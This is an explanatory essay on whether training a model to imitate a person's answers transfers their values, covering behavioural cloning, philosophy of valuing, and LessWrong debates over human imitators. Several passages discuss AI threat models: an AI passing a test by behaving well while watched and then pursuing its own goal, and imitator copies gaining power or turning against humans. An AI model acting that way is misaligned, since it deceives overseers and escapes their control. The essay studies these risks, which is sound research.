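# Whether imitating a person's answers captures their values or only their outputs

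## What it means to imitate a person's answers

Imitation learning trains a computer system to copy a demonstrator by fitting the system to records of the demonstrator's behaviour. Chatbots now depend on this method, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace to the late 1980s, when researchers built ALVINN, a driving program that turned camera images into control commands. They follow the method through robotics and video games to the writing of text. A developer can train a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) in the same way, by collecting a person's answers to many questions and training the model to answer as that person would.

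Some of a person's answers are about facts, and others are about what is good, right or permissible. People disagree about what a model has learned when it matches the second kind. On one view, it has inherited the person's value judgements along with their knowledge, because the training copies both. Critics reply that answers don't determine the person's values, that imitation picks up style more readily than substance, or that a model which does well on familiar questions goes wrong on unfamiliar ones. Part of the disagreement is about what "imitate" and "values" mean, and both words have a fairly precise meaning in the simplest case.

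### Behavioural cloning, step by step

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a setup in which a person answers each of a set of questions with a string of text. These question-answer pairs are used to train a model to produce answers similar to the person's. The model has to match the person's *input-output function*, the rule that assigns to each question, in its context, the person's answer or the probabilities of their possible answers.

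The most direct way to match it is behavioural cloning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits to a 1989 paper by Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The trainer looks up the probability of the answer that the person in fact gave, takes its logarithm and reverses the sign. The result, the *loss*, is zero when the model was certain of the recorded answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the loss over all the pairs falls, and repeats. For N pairs of question x and answer y, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the loss as

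$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ stands for the parameters. Language models produce text in small pieces, or tokens, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.45.

Ines is an invented country vet with two recorded answers. When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", she wrongly wrote "Sydney". When asked "May a vet tell an owner a comforting lie about a dying dog?", she wrote "No". The probabilities below are also invented, and the losses follow from them, using natural logarithms.

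| Question | Ines's answer | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Comforting lie | No | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 3.22 | | 0.33 |

Before training, the model put most of its probability on Canberra. Training moved it to Sydney because the loss depends only on the probability of what Ines wrote. The loss has no term for truth, and no label marks one question as factual and the other as moral. The size of the adjustment doesn't depend on the subject either. A network computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. Differentiating the loss shows that the upward push on the recorded answer's score is 1 minus its current probability. "Sydney" gets a push of 0.9 and "No" a push of 0.6 only because the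 model had given "Sydney" the lower probability. Although the loss treats both kinds of answer alike, the network may well fit one kind faster, or more generally, than the other because of tendencies from its earlier training.

People also answer the same question inconsistently. Suppose someone asks Ines ten times over a year whether it is permissible to put down a healthy dog at its owner's request, and she says yes seven times. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the model gives it 0.9, the average loss is 0.76. The excess of 0.15 is the KL divergence between Ines's probabilities and the model's, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) states the loss of behavioural cloning directly as such a divergence. Minimising the divergence is equivalent to minimising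 the average loss, because the remaining 0.61 comes from the variation in Ines's answers, which training the model cannot reduce. In practice, hardly anyone answers the same question ten times. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note, the imitator normally receives only the expert's choice (a "hard label"), not the probabilities behind it (a "soft label"), so it has to estimate how often Ines would say yes from her answers to similar questions.

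With enough data, and under certain conditions, imitation can closely estimate how likely a person is to give each answer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) consider a finite list Π of candidate policies and assume that it includes the demonstrator's own. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. They prove that with n recorded runs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between copy and demonstrator (a measure of the gap between two distributions) is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. For a million candidates, a 1% chance of failure and 10,000 recorded answers, this bound is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 2. The result holds even if the demonstrator acts partly at random or performs badly. But it covers only situations from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy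 on new kinds of questions. Small errors can also build up when each action affects the next situation.

An imitator can also be trained adversarially. In the method Arbital describes, a second model, the distinguisher, classifies answers as the imitator's or the person's, and the imitator scores when the distinguisher misclassifies its answers as the person's. The distinguisher can detect a copy that fails at something the person always manages, such as solving a Sudoku, but it can miss subtler differences, such as a hidden message in a drawing. Scoring by log-probability avoids hidden messages, but the score is hard to interpret in absolute terms, because an average loss of 0.61 is the best possible on the question of the healthy dog and poor on a question that Ines always answers the same way. Language modelling uses the log-probability score, so it is the natural one to assume when people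 speak of a model that copies someone's answers.

### One person, a crowd, and the internet

Ines's copy has a single source, but imitation learning often uses a crowd. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define the "expert" being imitated as one agent or several. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2016) argues that imitation is a dominant way of training machines, although few people describe it that way. His examples are object recognition systems, which copy human labellers, and translation systems, which copy human translators.

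A model that imitates a group of people matches the proportions of their answers. If 60 vets in 100 always refuse to put down a healthy dog and 40 always agree, the model's best prediction is a 0.6 probability of refusal, the same as for a single vet who refuses 60% of the time. The difference between a divided group and a wavering individual shows over several questions. Suppose the 60 vets who refuse are also strict about lying, and the other 40 are lenient about both. A model that answers each question separately at those rates will be strict on one and lenient on the other 48% of the time, though none of the 100 vets holds that combination of views. Such a model may accurately reflect the profession's answers to each question without sharing the outlook of any vet in it.

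*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of internet text, and fine-tuning, in which it learns from a smaller chosen set, share the objective of predicting the next token. Only the data differ. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a page is likely to continue, whoever wrote it, so its output will probably condemn theft after the opening of a sermon but may defend it halfway through a crime novel. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises work by Haas and colleagues on testing the morals of language models, lists as one obstacle that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable one. A copy of Ines would usually begin as such a predictor, and fine-tuning on her answers would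 then narrow it. On subjects her answers never touch, its verdicts are likely to reflect the pre-training text more than her views.

### What "capturing values" can mean

Someone who claims that a copy captures Ines's values might mean that it *reproduces* her verdicts, *extends* them, *acts* on them, or *holds* the values as she does. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. The argument that a copy must share her values if nobody can tell its answers from hers also depends on which of these "share" means.

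Suppose that Ines, a vet, has answered 2,000 questions about honesty in her work, such as whether to tell an owner that a cat has only weeks to live or whether to admit a mistake in surgery. She always favors telling the truth. A researcher holds back 200 of her answers, trains a model to imitate her using the other 1,800, and finds that it gives the same answer as Ines on 195 of the 200.

The researcher then describes a man with advanced dementia who asks every morning where his wife is. She died years ago, and the researcher asks whether the nurse must tell him so each time. The copy answers yes, but Ines would say no, so the copy has failed to extend her verdicts to this case. She always objected to lying because it takes a decision away from someone able to make it, and this man has no decision to make. "Never deceive anyone" and her narrower principle lead to the same verdict on all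 2,000 questions she answered, so none of her recorded answers favours one over the other.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, treats such failures as built into the method, because the model learns the path the expert took but not why it was a good one or what to do when no example fits. That is too strong as a general rule. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list as an advantage of imitation that a model can pick up patterns in the expert's behaviour and handle unseen situations that are structurally similar. But whether the nurse's case is similar to the vet's depends on which features of a lie matter, and the copy responds to different features than Ines does.

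Suppose another copy of Ines happens to answer the question about the nurse as she would. Her practice lets it write to clients and instructs it to keep complaints down. When the practice loses a blood sample, the copy tells the animal's owner that the laboratory was slow. The next day, a colleague asks it whether a vet may send such a message, and it says no, as Ines would. The copy has reproduced her judgement about lying and extended it to a new case, but it has not acted on it. Its training data contained what Ines said about lying but none of the letters she wrote. A trainer could have collected those letters, which are also text, and trained the copy to imitate them too, but a questionnaire does not supply them.

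This split also appears outside the invented case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, divide ethical competence into the ability to understand moral reasons and the ability to act on them, and judge that current language models are far better at understanding. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, likewise found that some gave moral justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

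Holding a value is the most demanding sense, and philosophers disagree about what it takes even in people. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) starts from Samuel Scheffler's account, in which a person who values opera believes it is worthwhile, is prone to certain emotions about it, feels that those emotions are appropriate, and treats facts about opera as reasons when deciding what to do. A person can have the belief without the rest, for example by judging the Icelandic sagas valuable while being unmoved by them. Kubala argues that a person can also have the rest without the belief. In his example, Rafael follows football passionately and thinks his disappointments are fitting, but sincerely denies that football is worth anything. If Rafael gave that denial on a questionnaire, his answer would not show that he values football.

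In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) compare two accounts of what it is to value something. On the surface-account, it is to have the right dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On the layer-account, it is to have a mental state that represents the thing as valuable and causes those dispositions. They imagine Barak, who is so depressed that he no longer makes any effort for his partner or responds to her troubles, yet sincerely says that he values the partnership. He has stopped valuing it on the surface-account but may still value it on the layer-account. A copy trained on Barak's answers would repeat his assertion, but the assertion alone would not settle whether the copy valued anything, because the surface-account requires much more than talk and the layer-account requires an inner state for which talk is only evidence.

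UAB Reporter (2026), the news page of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains a related distinction in describing the paper by Haas and colleagues. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes from the same work the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. This worry applies to Ines's copy, since a copy that answered for her reasons could be expected to extend her verdicts to new cases as she would. But a copy can be faithful to a person without being morally competent, since a copy of a bigot that answered for the bigot's reasons would capture his values and still fail any sensible test of moral competence.

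### Facts and values as targets

A value judgement, or verdict, need not be moral. In *Philosophy and Value*, Steinert gives the example of saying that a wooden frame looks good, and separates such evaluative claims from claims about what somebody ought to do. Ines's answers could include both kinds, and for both it is much harder to say what would make an answer mistaken.

The copy's answer about Australia can be tested for fidelity to Ines and for truth. "Sydney" is faithful to her but false. Anyone with an atlas can find the error without consulting her, and a trainer who wanted a knowledgeable model more than a faithful one could correct the record before training. For her verdict on comforting lies, fidelity is the only undisputed test. A copy that answers "Yes" where she would answer "No" has failed as a copy. Whether Ines's own verdict is right is a separate question, and whether that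 question has an answer depends on one's view of ethics.

On a simple subjectivist view, her verdict reports or expresses her own attitude, and there is no standard beyond her, except perhaps what she would think after more reflection. Other views do supply a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* surveys theories on which to be valuable is to be the fitting object of some attitude, such as admiration, and a person can admire what does not merit it. If so, a perfect copy of Ines copies her moral errors just as it copies her mistakes about geography. Snoswell and colleagues take a position in between, arguing that there is often no single correct moral answer where reasonable people may reasonably disagree. The field tends to proceed as if there were one. Of the 69 studies they surveyed on the ethical competence of language models, 52 compared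 the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of a crowd or of experts, so a high score shows agreement with whoever supplied the standard.

Many judgements also rest on facts. If Ines approves of an operation because she overestimates how often it succeeds, the copy may reproduce an approval that she would withdraw if she saw the figures. The figures serve the same purpose as the atlas, but they correct only the factual part of her judgement.

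What a copy must reproduce also depends on what a moral verdict is. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) opens with three claims that are each plausible but together seem inconsistent: that moral judgements express beliefs, that making one is necessarily connected with having some motive to act on it, and that motives consist partly of desires. A philosopher who rejects the connection with motivation can treat "No, a vet may not lie" as a belief much like the belief about Australia, and hold the copy to the same standard as in geography. But if the connection holds, a copy that gives Ines's answer with no tendency at all to act on it lacks the state of mind she expresses when she gives that answer.

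## The case that copying the answers copies the values

The argument that a copy must share a person's values starts from a picture of the brain as something that turns inputs into outputs. A question reaches Ines through her ears, her brain works on it, and an answer comes out of her mouth. Suppose a machine turned every input into the same outputs with the same probabilities. Her friends could write to it for years without noticing a difference, and it is hard to say which part of her values it would lack. As a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

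1. A person's brain computes an input-output function that covers every situation the person could meet.
2. The person's value judgements are among the outputs of this function.
3. A copy that matches the function gives every output with the same probability as the person, so it matches their value judgements too.
4. Values make a difference only through what the person would say or do in some situation, so a copy that matches all of that has left nothing about the values out.

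If all four are true, the copy has the person's values in every sense that makes a difference.

The claim that a brain computes an input-output function can mean two things. One is that a person in a given situation has some probability of saying each thing, which is nearly trivial. The other is that a computer could reproduce those probabilities, which is a substantive claim about brains, and the argument needs it too. A copy that matches Ines's function in every situation she could meet also matches her verdicts by definition, but her 2,000 recorded answers cover very few of those situations. Most of the philosophical dispute is over the last premise. Someone who holds the surface-account of valuing can accept much but not all of it, because that account also counts feelings, which a keyboard doesn't transmit. Someone who holds the layer-account will reject it, as will anyone persuaded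 by Ned Block's imaginary machine, which produces every right reply from a lookup table.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine counts as intelligent if a human interrogator can't identify it as a machine after a few minutes of talk. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the test to morality in 2000. A machine passes their moral Turing test if nobody can tell it from a human in a conversation about moral actions. According to Estrada's *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018), they reasoned that moral behaviour is part of behaviour in general, so a machine that behaves just like a human will also behave like one in moral matters.

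This test is a lower standard than the numbered argument sets. The machine only has to answer as some human might, not as Ines would. A model that approved of comforting lies could pass despite differing from her, because plenty of people approve of such lies.

Arnold and Scheutz reject the test because it relies on imitation, which they think creates "an unbridgeable gulf between its method and its goal". They take the goal to be a machine that is a genuine moral agent, and a convincing performance doesn't make one. Estrada also reports the argument that a test of everything the machine does, not only what it says, would fare no better. He responds that whether this matters depends on what the test is for. People who worry about value alignment (making AI systems conform to human values) don't need the machine to be a moral agent. A mindless automaton could endanger them if it had the wrong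 goal, but not if it reliably did what they wanted. So Arnold and Scheutz have a case against calling a successful copy of Ines morally competent, but not against the claim that it does what she would do.

Estrada would prefer to drop imitation. He takes the idea of "fair play" from a 1947 lecture by Turing. Under fair play, people should judge a machine by the standards they already apply to humans at the same task. For a verdict about lying, that presumably means asking whether the verdict is good, regardless of whether Ines would have given it, so the argument from copying becomes irrelevant.

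### Replacing the world one person at a time

Roko, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, tries to prove that an AI indistinguishable from a human would be aligned in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*. The post begins with a much stronger form of the Turing test, which requires that for any human H there is a machine m(H) whose output no detector can statistically distinguish from H's. The detector may combine machines and people, but can use at most 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total, or 10^35 in the version on the Effective Altruism Forum. It compares many copies of H, living through about a year from various ordinary starting states such as sleepy, surprised or slightly drunk, with as many copies of m(H).

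Roko expects such machines to be possible because the brain is a computer, just as the heart is a pump. Another material can compute any function the brain computes, and then no test will distinguish the machine from the brain. Roko doesn't consider noise in the brain much of an obstacle, since a brain that couldn't correct most of it couldn't sustain a long train of thought.

The post defines a friendly, or aligned, AI in two ways. Under the first definition, an AI is friendly if it leads to exactly the outcome, or the same probabilities of outcomes, that would have followed if the current system of human government had continued. Under the second, an AI is friendly relative to a utility function U, a rule that scores outcomes, if it scores as well as the best possible team of at most 10 billion humans could with roughly the Earth's present resources.

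To show that an AI of the first kind is possible, Roko imagines making the most accurate possible copy of every person on Earth, then swapping people for their copies one at a time, starting with, say, the president of the United States. If the first swap made a statistically detectable difference to what happens in the world, then the rest of the world, including everyone not yet replaced, would have distinguished the copy from the president, and the copy would have failed the strong Turing test. The copy passes by assumption, so the swap makes no detectable difference. The same reasoning applies to each later swap, until copies hold every position with any formal or informal control over the world. The proof for the second definition is the same, except that it starts from the team that would do best by U. In practice, nobody would have to be removed from office. The copies could receive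 information from the world, and robotic police and soldiers, for example, could carry out their decisions.

The first definition compares only outcomes, but values are part of what makes people act as they do, so if the proof works, the copies have captured those values in the sense of acting on them. That is more than a questionnaire could establish about Ines. The second definition gives weaker support to the claim about values, because somebody has to supply U, which settles what is worth pursuing before the copies start work. The copies provide the ability to pursue it. Roko also lets the ideal team include any human who could naturally exist. Since nobody can record the answers of a person who has never lived, the second proof shows at most that a suitable set of machines is possible, and gives no way of training one.

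### What small errors add up to

The proof goes from "no detector can find a difference" to "there is no difference", and it does so about eight billion times. Suppose that replacing one person changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε. Replacing N people then changes it by at most Nε. If each copy is accurate to one part in a million, the bound for eight billion people is

$$N\varepsilon = 8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 8{,}000$$

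A probability can't change by more than 1, so a bound of 8,000 guarantees nothing. Each copy would have to be accurate to about one part in a trillion to keep the total change within one percentage point.

That is the worst case, in which every error pushes the same way. If the errors were independent and equally likely to push either way, most would cancel out, and the typical total would be about 0.09. But copies from the same training process probably share their faults. If each were slightly more agreeable than its original, the errors would add up. Replacing only 10,000 office-holders, with an error of one part in a million each, would keep even the worst case at 0.01, so the argument is far more secure for replacing a government than for replacing everyone on the planet.

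The limit on the detector's computation causes a separate difficulty, because the detector in the proof is the rest of the world. Eight billion people living for a year amount to about 2.5 × 10^17 seconds of brain activity. Estimates of how much computation a brain does differ by orders of magnitude, but a year of everyone's thinking fits within 10^30 FLOP only if a brain does less than about 4 × 10^12 operations per second, and within 10^35 only if it does less than about 4 × 10^17. If the true figure is 10^15, the world reaches the smaller limit in about 35 hours, so the LessWrong version of the proof doesn't cover anything that happens after the second day. The larger limit easily covers a year. These figures count only brains, but the rest of the world also contains computers, weather and everything else that reacts to what a president does.

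At 10^15 operations per second, even the larger limit allows only about 400 reruns of the world's year, too few to reliably detect a change of less than about five percentage points in the chance of, for example, a close election going one way. Roko admits that simulating the whole world to check one politician is overkill and suggests that a detector at the "local interface" around each person would work roughly as well. If the detector is one person talking with the copy for a year, the larger limit allows about three trillion such years, enough to detect a change of around one in a million. But that is the same accuracy that gave the useless bound of 8,000. One commenter thought the chance of any AI passing the strong test was below 1%, at least without the help of an existing superintelligence.

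The arithmetic doesn't apply to a perfect copy, because ε is then zero and so is any multiple of it. Another commenter had suggested that individually flawless copies might still behave unexpectedly as a group, just as adding single grains of sand eventually sets off a small avalanche. Roko replied that a group of copies would follow the same probabilities as a group of people, which is correct if each copy is exact. If the copies are inexact, the avalanche is a fair analogy for how errors too small to detect could become a large one.

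### A test or a definition

The longest exchange in the comments on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* is about what passing the test means. The commenter jimrandomh objected that an AI cleverer than a human would work out that it was in a test, behave as its testers wished, and follow its own goal once the test was over. Roko answered that such an AI would have failed, because passing requires it to act like the human it imitates in all circumstances, including when nobody is looking.

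The objector replied that a test is something people do before the result matters. Suppose a bank tests applicants for trustworthiness, and one passes, gets the job and steals the money. Saying that the applicant therefore failed the test would miss the purpose of testing. The test would also be almost worthless if the bank had advertised the job on a forum for con artists who are superb actors. Roko responded that the strong Turing test is a mathematical criterion, not a procedure that anyone carries out. Like a building's centre of mass, it exists whether or not anybody has measured it. In that case, the objector said, the argument comes down to "aligned AI = aligned AI". Roko disagreed, because a human might also kill you if given the chance, and the copy only has to do so with the same probability. Roko considered the criterion useful because history shows what happens when millions of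 humans live together.

Both sides have a point, partly because the post and Roko's replies define the test differently. The post describes a test covering a year of life from ordinary starting states. Someone could in principle run that test, but a copy could pass it and then behave differently in its second year, or when given an army. Roko's replies extend the test to all circumstances, so the proof covers the second year and the army, but only because the premise already includes them. The argument still has some content, since it goes from a claim about individual people to a claim about the whole world. But using the proof requires already knowing whether this particular machine will betray anyone, which the proof can't help establish.

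The numbered argument about values is in the same position. If a machine matches Ines everywhere, it matches her verdict on the nurse and the man with dementia. But an examiner who has seen it match her on 195 questions out of 200 doesn't know whether it matches her everywhere. One participant suggested restating the post as a conditional claim that if someone can build a machine that produces human imitators, the technical problem of alignment mostly goes away, leaving the problems of human politics and of stopping others from building something more dangerous. The participant thought all three tasks, including building the machine, were hard. Roko thought that building imitators was by far the easiest, and that choosing the smallest model that could mimic a person would exclude hidden schemes.

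### Imitators that ask

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, had earlier suggested a way to gather data for such imitators in another LessWrong post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. A group of people lives in a house with a computer that shows them pictures, videos and sounds, and they respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything between keystrokes is an observation. A learner uses this record to select the most probable policy from a set that includes the group's real one, and the developers freeze the policy when they are satisfied. Then they run a great many copies of it at far more than human speed. Cohen wondered whether enough copies could police the world and prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

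When the data come from several households, each observation includes the household's number. The learner can draw on all the records, and the operator enters a number to choose which household it imitates. A system that imitates vets, built the same way, could answer as a strict vet or a lenient one instead of mixing their views into a position no vet holds.

In the comments, Cohen then described a learner that acts for itself only when it expects to learn little from seeing what the humans would do next, and otherwise calls them in. If that expected gain in information is below a threshold ε, the KL divergence between the household's probabilities and the learner's is below ε divided by the probability that the learner assigns to the true policy. With a threshold of 0.001 and a probability of 0.01 on the true policy, the divergence is below 0.1. If that probability is only one in a million,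 the same threshold allows a divergence of up to 1,000, which is too loose a bound to offer any protection.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a related method and proves results about it. The imitator keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted so far. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it. When the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator instead of choosing an action itself.

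Suppose two candidate models of Ines remain. Asked about putting down a healthy dog, one answers yes with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6. The imitator gives each answer the lower of the two candidates' probabilities, so it answers yes with probability 0.6, answers no with probability 0.3, and asks Ines the remaining tenth of the time. Asked whether the nurse must tell the man his wife is dead, a candidate that follows "never deceive anyone" answers yes with probability 1, and a candidate that follows Ines's narrower principle answers no with probability 1. The lower probability is then zero for both answers, so the imitator always asks Ines, whereas an ordinary copy would have given the wrong answer without warning.

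This requires the narrower principle to be among the candidates with enough weight to count, and Ines to be available. Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's real policy is on a known list of possibilities, which may be infinite. Their training never ends, although the requests become rarer. Under these conditions, they can put an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout. They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, the imitator made about 487 requests per run, or roughly one for every 25 recommendations, and no client ever quit.

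### How accurate the copy has to be

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, argued in a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than a merely capable machine, and that it would have to model human values accurately. Cohen replied that moderate errors about values are not particularly dangerous in an imitator. An agent that maximises reward can do terrible things because of a slight mistake in its goal. But modelling a person as not caring about human life at all is an extreme error, which training on human behaviour should remove. People also pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, and a reasonably accurate imitation of them would do the same.

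Cohen and Hutter (2025) begin *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. The rest of the paper rebuts six counterarguments, most of them about part of the imitator taking over its behaviour.

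The historical half of that argument is weak. Nobody has ruled the whole world, but nobody has had the means to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they had the means. The claim about extinction is stronger because it relies on something almost everyone wants. For the same reason, it is little evidence about values in general. A copy could get most of Ines's verdicts on honesty wrong and still not want humanity to go extinct, and neither would an accurate copy of a tyrant who wanted living subjects. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators would probably not cause extinction, which requires a much less faithful copy than capturing a person's values does.

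Cohen and Hutter's argument also doesn't apply directly to today's chatbots. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), which they wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes the leading language models as agents trained by reward, with a KL penalty to keep them close to a base model that only predicts. The paper argues that this constraint is unreliable.

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, wanted AI systems to learn people's reasoning as well as their conclusions. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he compares this "learning to reason from humans" with the search by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a complete theory of how an AI should reason and decide. Dewey would train a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval.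 It could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse, including rules of thumb, sanity checks and value judgements about which actions and consequences are desirable. When a situation is unfamiliar, the system should also notice this, act cautiously and check with people more often.

Copying Ines's steps could preserve more of her values than copying her verdicts. If her records showed that she asked each time whether the listener had a decision to make, a copy would have some basis for treating the man with dementia differently from a dog's owner. But people also approve steps one at a time that lead to a result they would have rejected, so a chain of endorsed steps gives less assurance than Dewey's description suggests.

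Dewey said he would be much more sceptical if the system had to imitate human judgement perfectly. He quoted Christiano, who has criticised plain mimicry elsewhere, as describing a wide crater of "good enough" behaviours around the right one. In this picture, a system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask users what they want, avoid manipulating them, and eventually reach the right behaviour. If that is correct, a copy can be mistaken about many of Ines's opinions, provided it has learned that she would want to be asked. Dewey put roughly 75% on this kind of research being more promising than MIRI's, but called his arguments "pretty loose". One of his doubts was that learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align a system far more powerful than a human, and he knew of very little work on that problem.

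### Copies of flawed people

A perfect copy of a person has all of that person's flaws. In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, shminux argued that people are reasonably benign while they have no great power over others, but that in unusual circumstances they quickly turn against other people, or even against humanity as a whole. On this view, imitators trained on harmless people and then given enormous computing power could be expected to form a clique hostile to the humans they were copied from. Wei Dai shared the concern that humans, and therefore imitations of humans, are not safe in extreme situations, and had written about it as "human safety problems". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, likewise warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous.

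All of this assumes that copying answers copies values, so it doesn't count against that claim. A copy could hardly inherit a person's ambition if imitation didn't transmit such things. But the argument does show that a faithful copy may be one nobody should want in charge.

One commenter on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* listed the failings of institutions, including dictatorship, corruption, aggression, pursuing measures instead of the goals they stand for, and absurd or monstrous projects from pyramids to genocide. A government of perfect copies would have the same tendencies. Roko replied that the outcome would be at least as good as what people would get without AI, and that, as far as Roko knew, nobody else had proposed a system with that property. Another commenter asked only for ordinary decency, and would count an AI as aligned if it had the values of the commenter's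 sexist uncle, whom the commenter called "totally decent".

The reply that copies would be no worse than human rule works if the copies hold the positions their originals would have held. Roko's first definition meets that condition. Cohen's proposal doesn't, because it uses the habits of an ordinary household to police the planet. He thought seven billion imitations would be enough, one to watch each person. When asked whether some of them might develop ambitions to take over the world, he said this worried him much less than the standard risks from AI, as long as the training data came from well-adjusted people. When Wei Dai later asked how he would keep the whole system safe, he said operators could control the flow of information and reward or punish the imitations almost for free, which he called "a dictator's dream". Wei Dai worried that maintaining such a power structure might corrupt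 the values of the real humans at the top.

What Ines would do with power over billions of people is technically part of her input-output function, so a perfect copy would do the same. But no questionnaire records it, and she may not know it herself. Human rulers also change their minds, grow old and die, and much of what makes human rule bearable depends on that. A policy frozen once the developers were satisfied with it would keep ruling as she would have ruled at that time.

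## The case that answers leave a person's values undetermined

What people do depends on what they want and on how well they go about getting it. Someone who makes a losing move at chess may have blundered or may be letting a child win, and the move alone doesn't show which. Critics of the argument from copying say that answers have the same problem, because a few answers are compatible with many different sets of values. On some accounts, even a person's complete input-output function is compatible with many.

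### Ten answers about lying

Marek, an invented colleague of Ines, answers ten questions about what a vet should say to clients. In nine, about matters such as a tumour, a bill and a botched operation, he says the vet should tell the truth. In the tenth, a widow asks whether her cat suffered on the night it died. The cat did suffer, but Marek says the vet should tell her it didn't.

At least three explanations fit all ten answers. Marek may value kindness as well as honesty, and put kindness first when the truth would hurt and the listener can't act on it; the other nine clients all had a decision to make. He may value only honesty and have made a mistake about the widow, perhaps because he pictured her face and stopped thinking. Or he may be following an unexamined childhood taboo against telling bereaved people anything distressing about a death, which applies whether or not it helps them.

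In an eleventh question, an old man asks how his dog looked at its last show. The dog looked dreadful, and he will never enter it again. If Marek values kindness, he will recommend a lie, but on the other two explanations he will recommend the truth. A question with two possible answers can't separate three explanations, so we need a twelfth question. In this one, a woman's cat has just died after taking a drug. She must decide whether to give the drug to her other cat, so she asks whether the first one suffered.

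| Explanation | First nine clients | Widow | Dog show | Second cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values kindness too | Truth | Lie | Lie | Truth |
| Made a mistake | Truth | Lie | Truth | Truth |
| Follows a taboo | Truth | Lie | Truth | Lie |

Training on the ten answers doesn't select a row. A model can bring the loss close to zero by using any feature that sets the widow's question apart, such as a listener with nothing to decide, a bereavement, or the word "widow". These features fit the ten answers equally well, so the copy's answer about the dog show depends on tendencies the model had before training on Marek's answers.

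### The same conduct from opposite values

Two more questions would settle which row Marek belongs in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no number of questions can settle. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict every action perfectly, which is as much as a perfect copy contains. The observer then tries to split the policy into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p, which may be rational or flawed, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with the policy π if

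$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs pass this test. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in a situation and 0 to everything else, and let p_g be the "greedy" planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate score. Three simple pairs then produce exactly the same conduct:

- (p_g, R_π), a rational planner whose reward is for doing just what the person does.
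- (−p_g, −R_π), an anti-rational planner, which always picks the lowest score, with the opposite reward.
- (p_π, 0), a fixed planner that produces π whatever reward it receives, with a reward of zero for everything.

Applied to Marek, these pairs mean that he wants to answer as he does and succeeds, that he wants to answer otherwise and fails every time, or that he wants nothing and runs through a routine. All three are contrived. But the reversal of signs also works on the pair that a sensible judge would choose, which Armstrong and Mindermann write with dots. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so

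$$(-\dot p)(-\dot R) = \dot p(-(-\dot R)) = \dot p(\dot R) = \pi$$

Marek's answers could come from an honest man who sometimes slips or from a man who loves deceit but nearly always fails to recommend it. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner that ignores its reward could produce that policy whatever the reward was.

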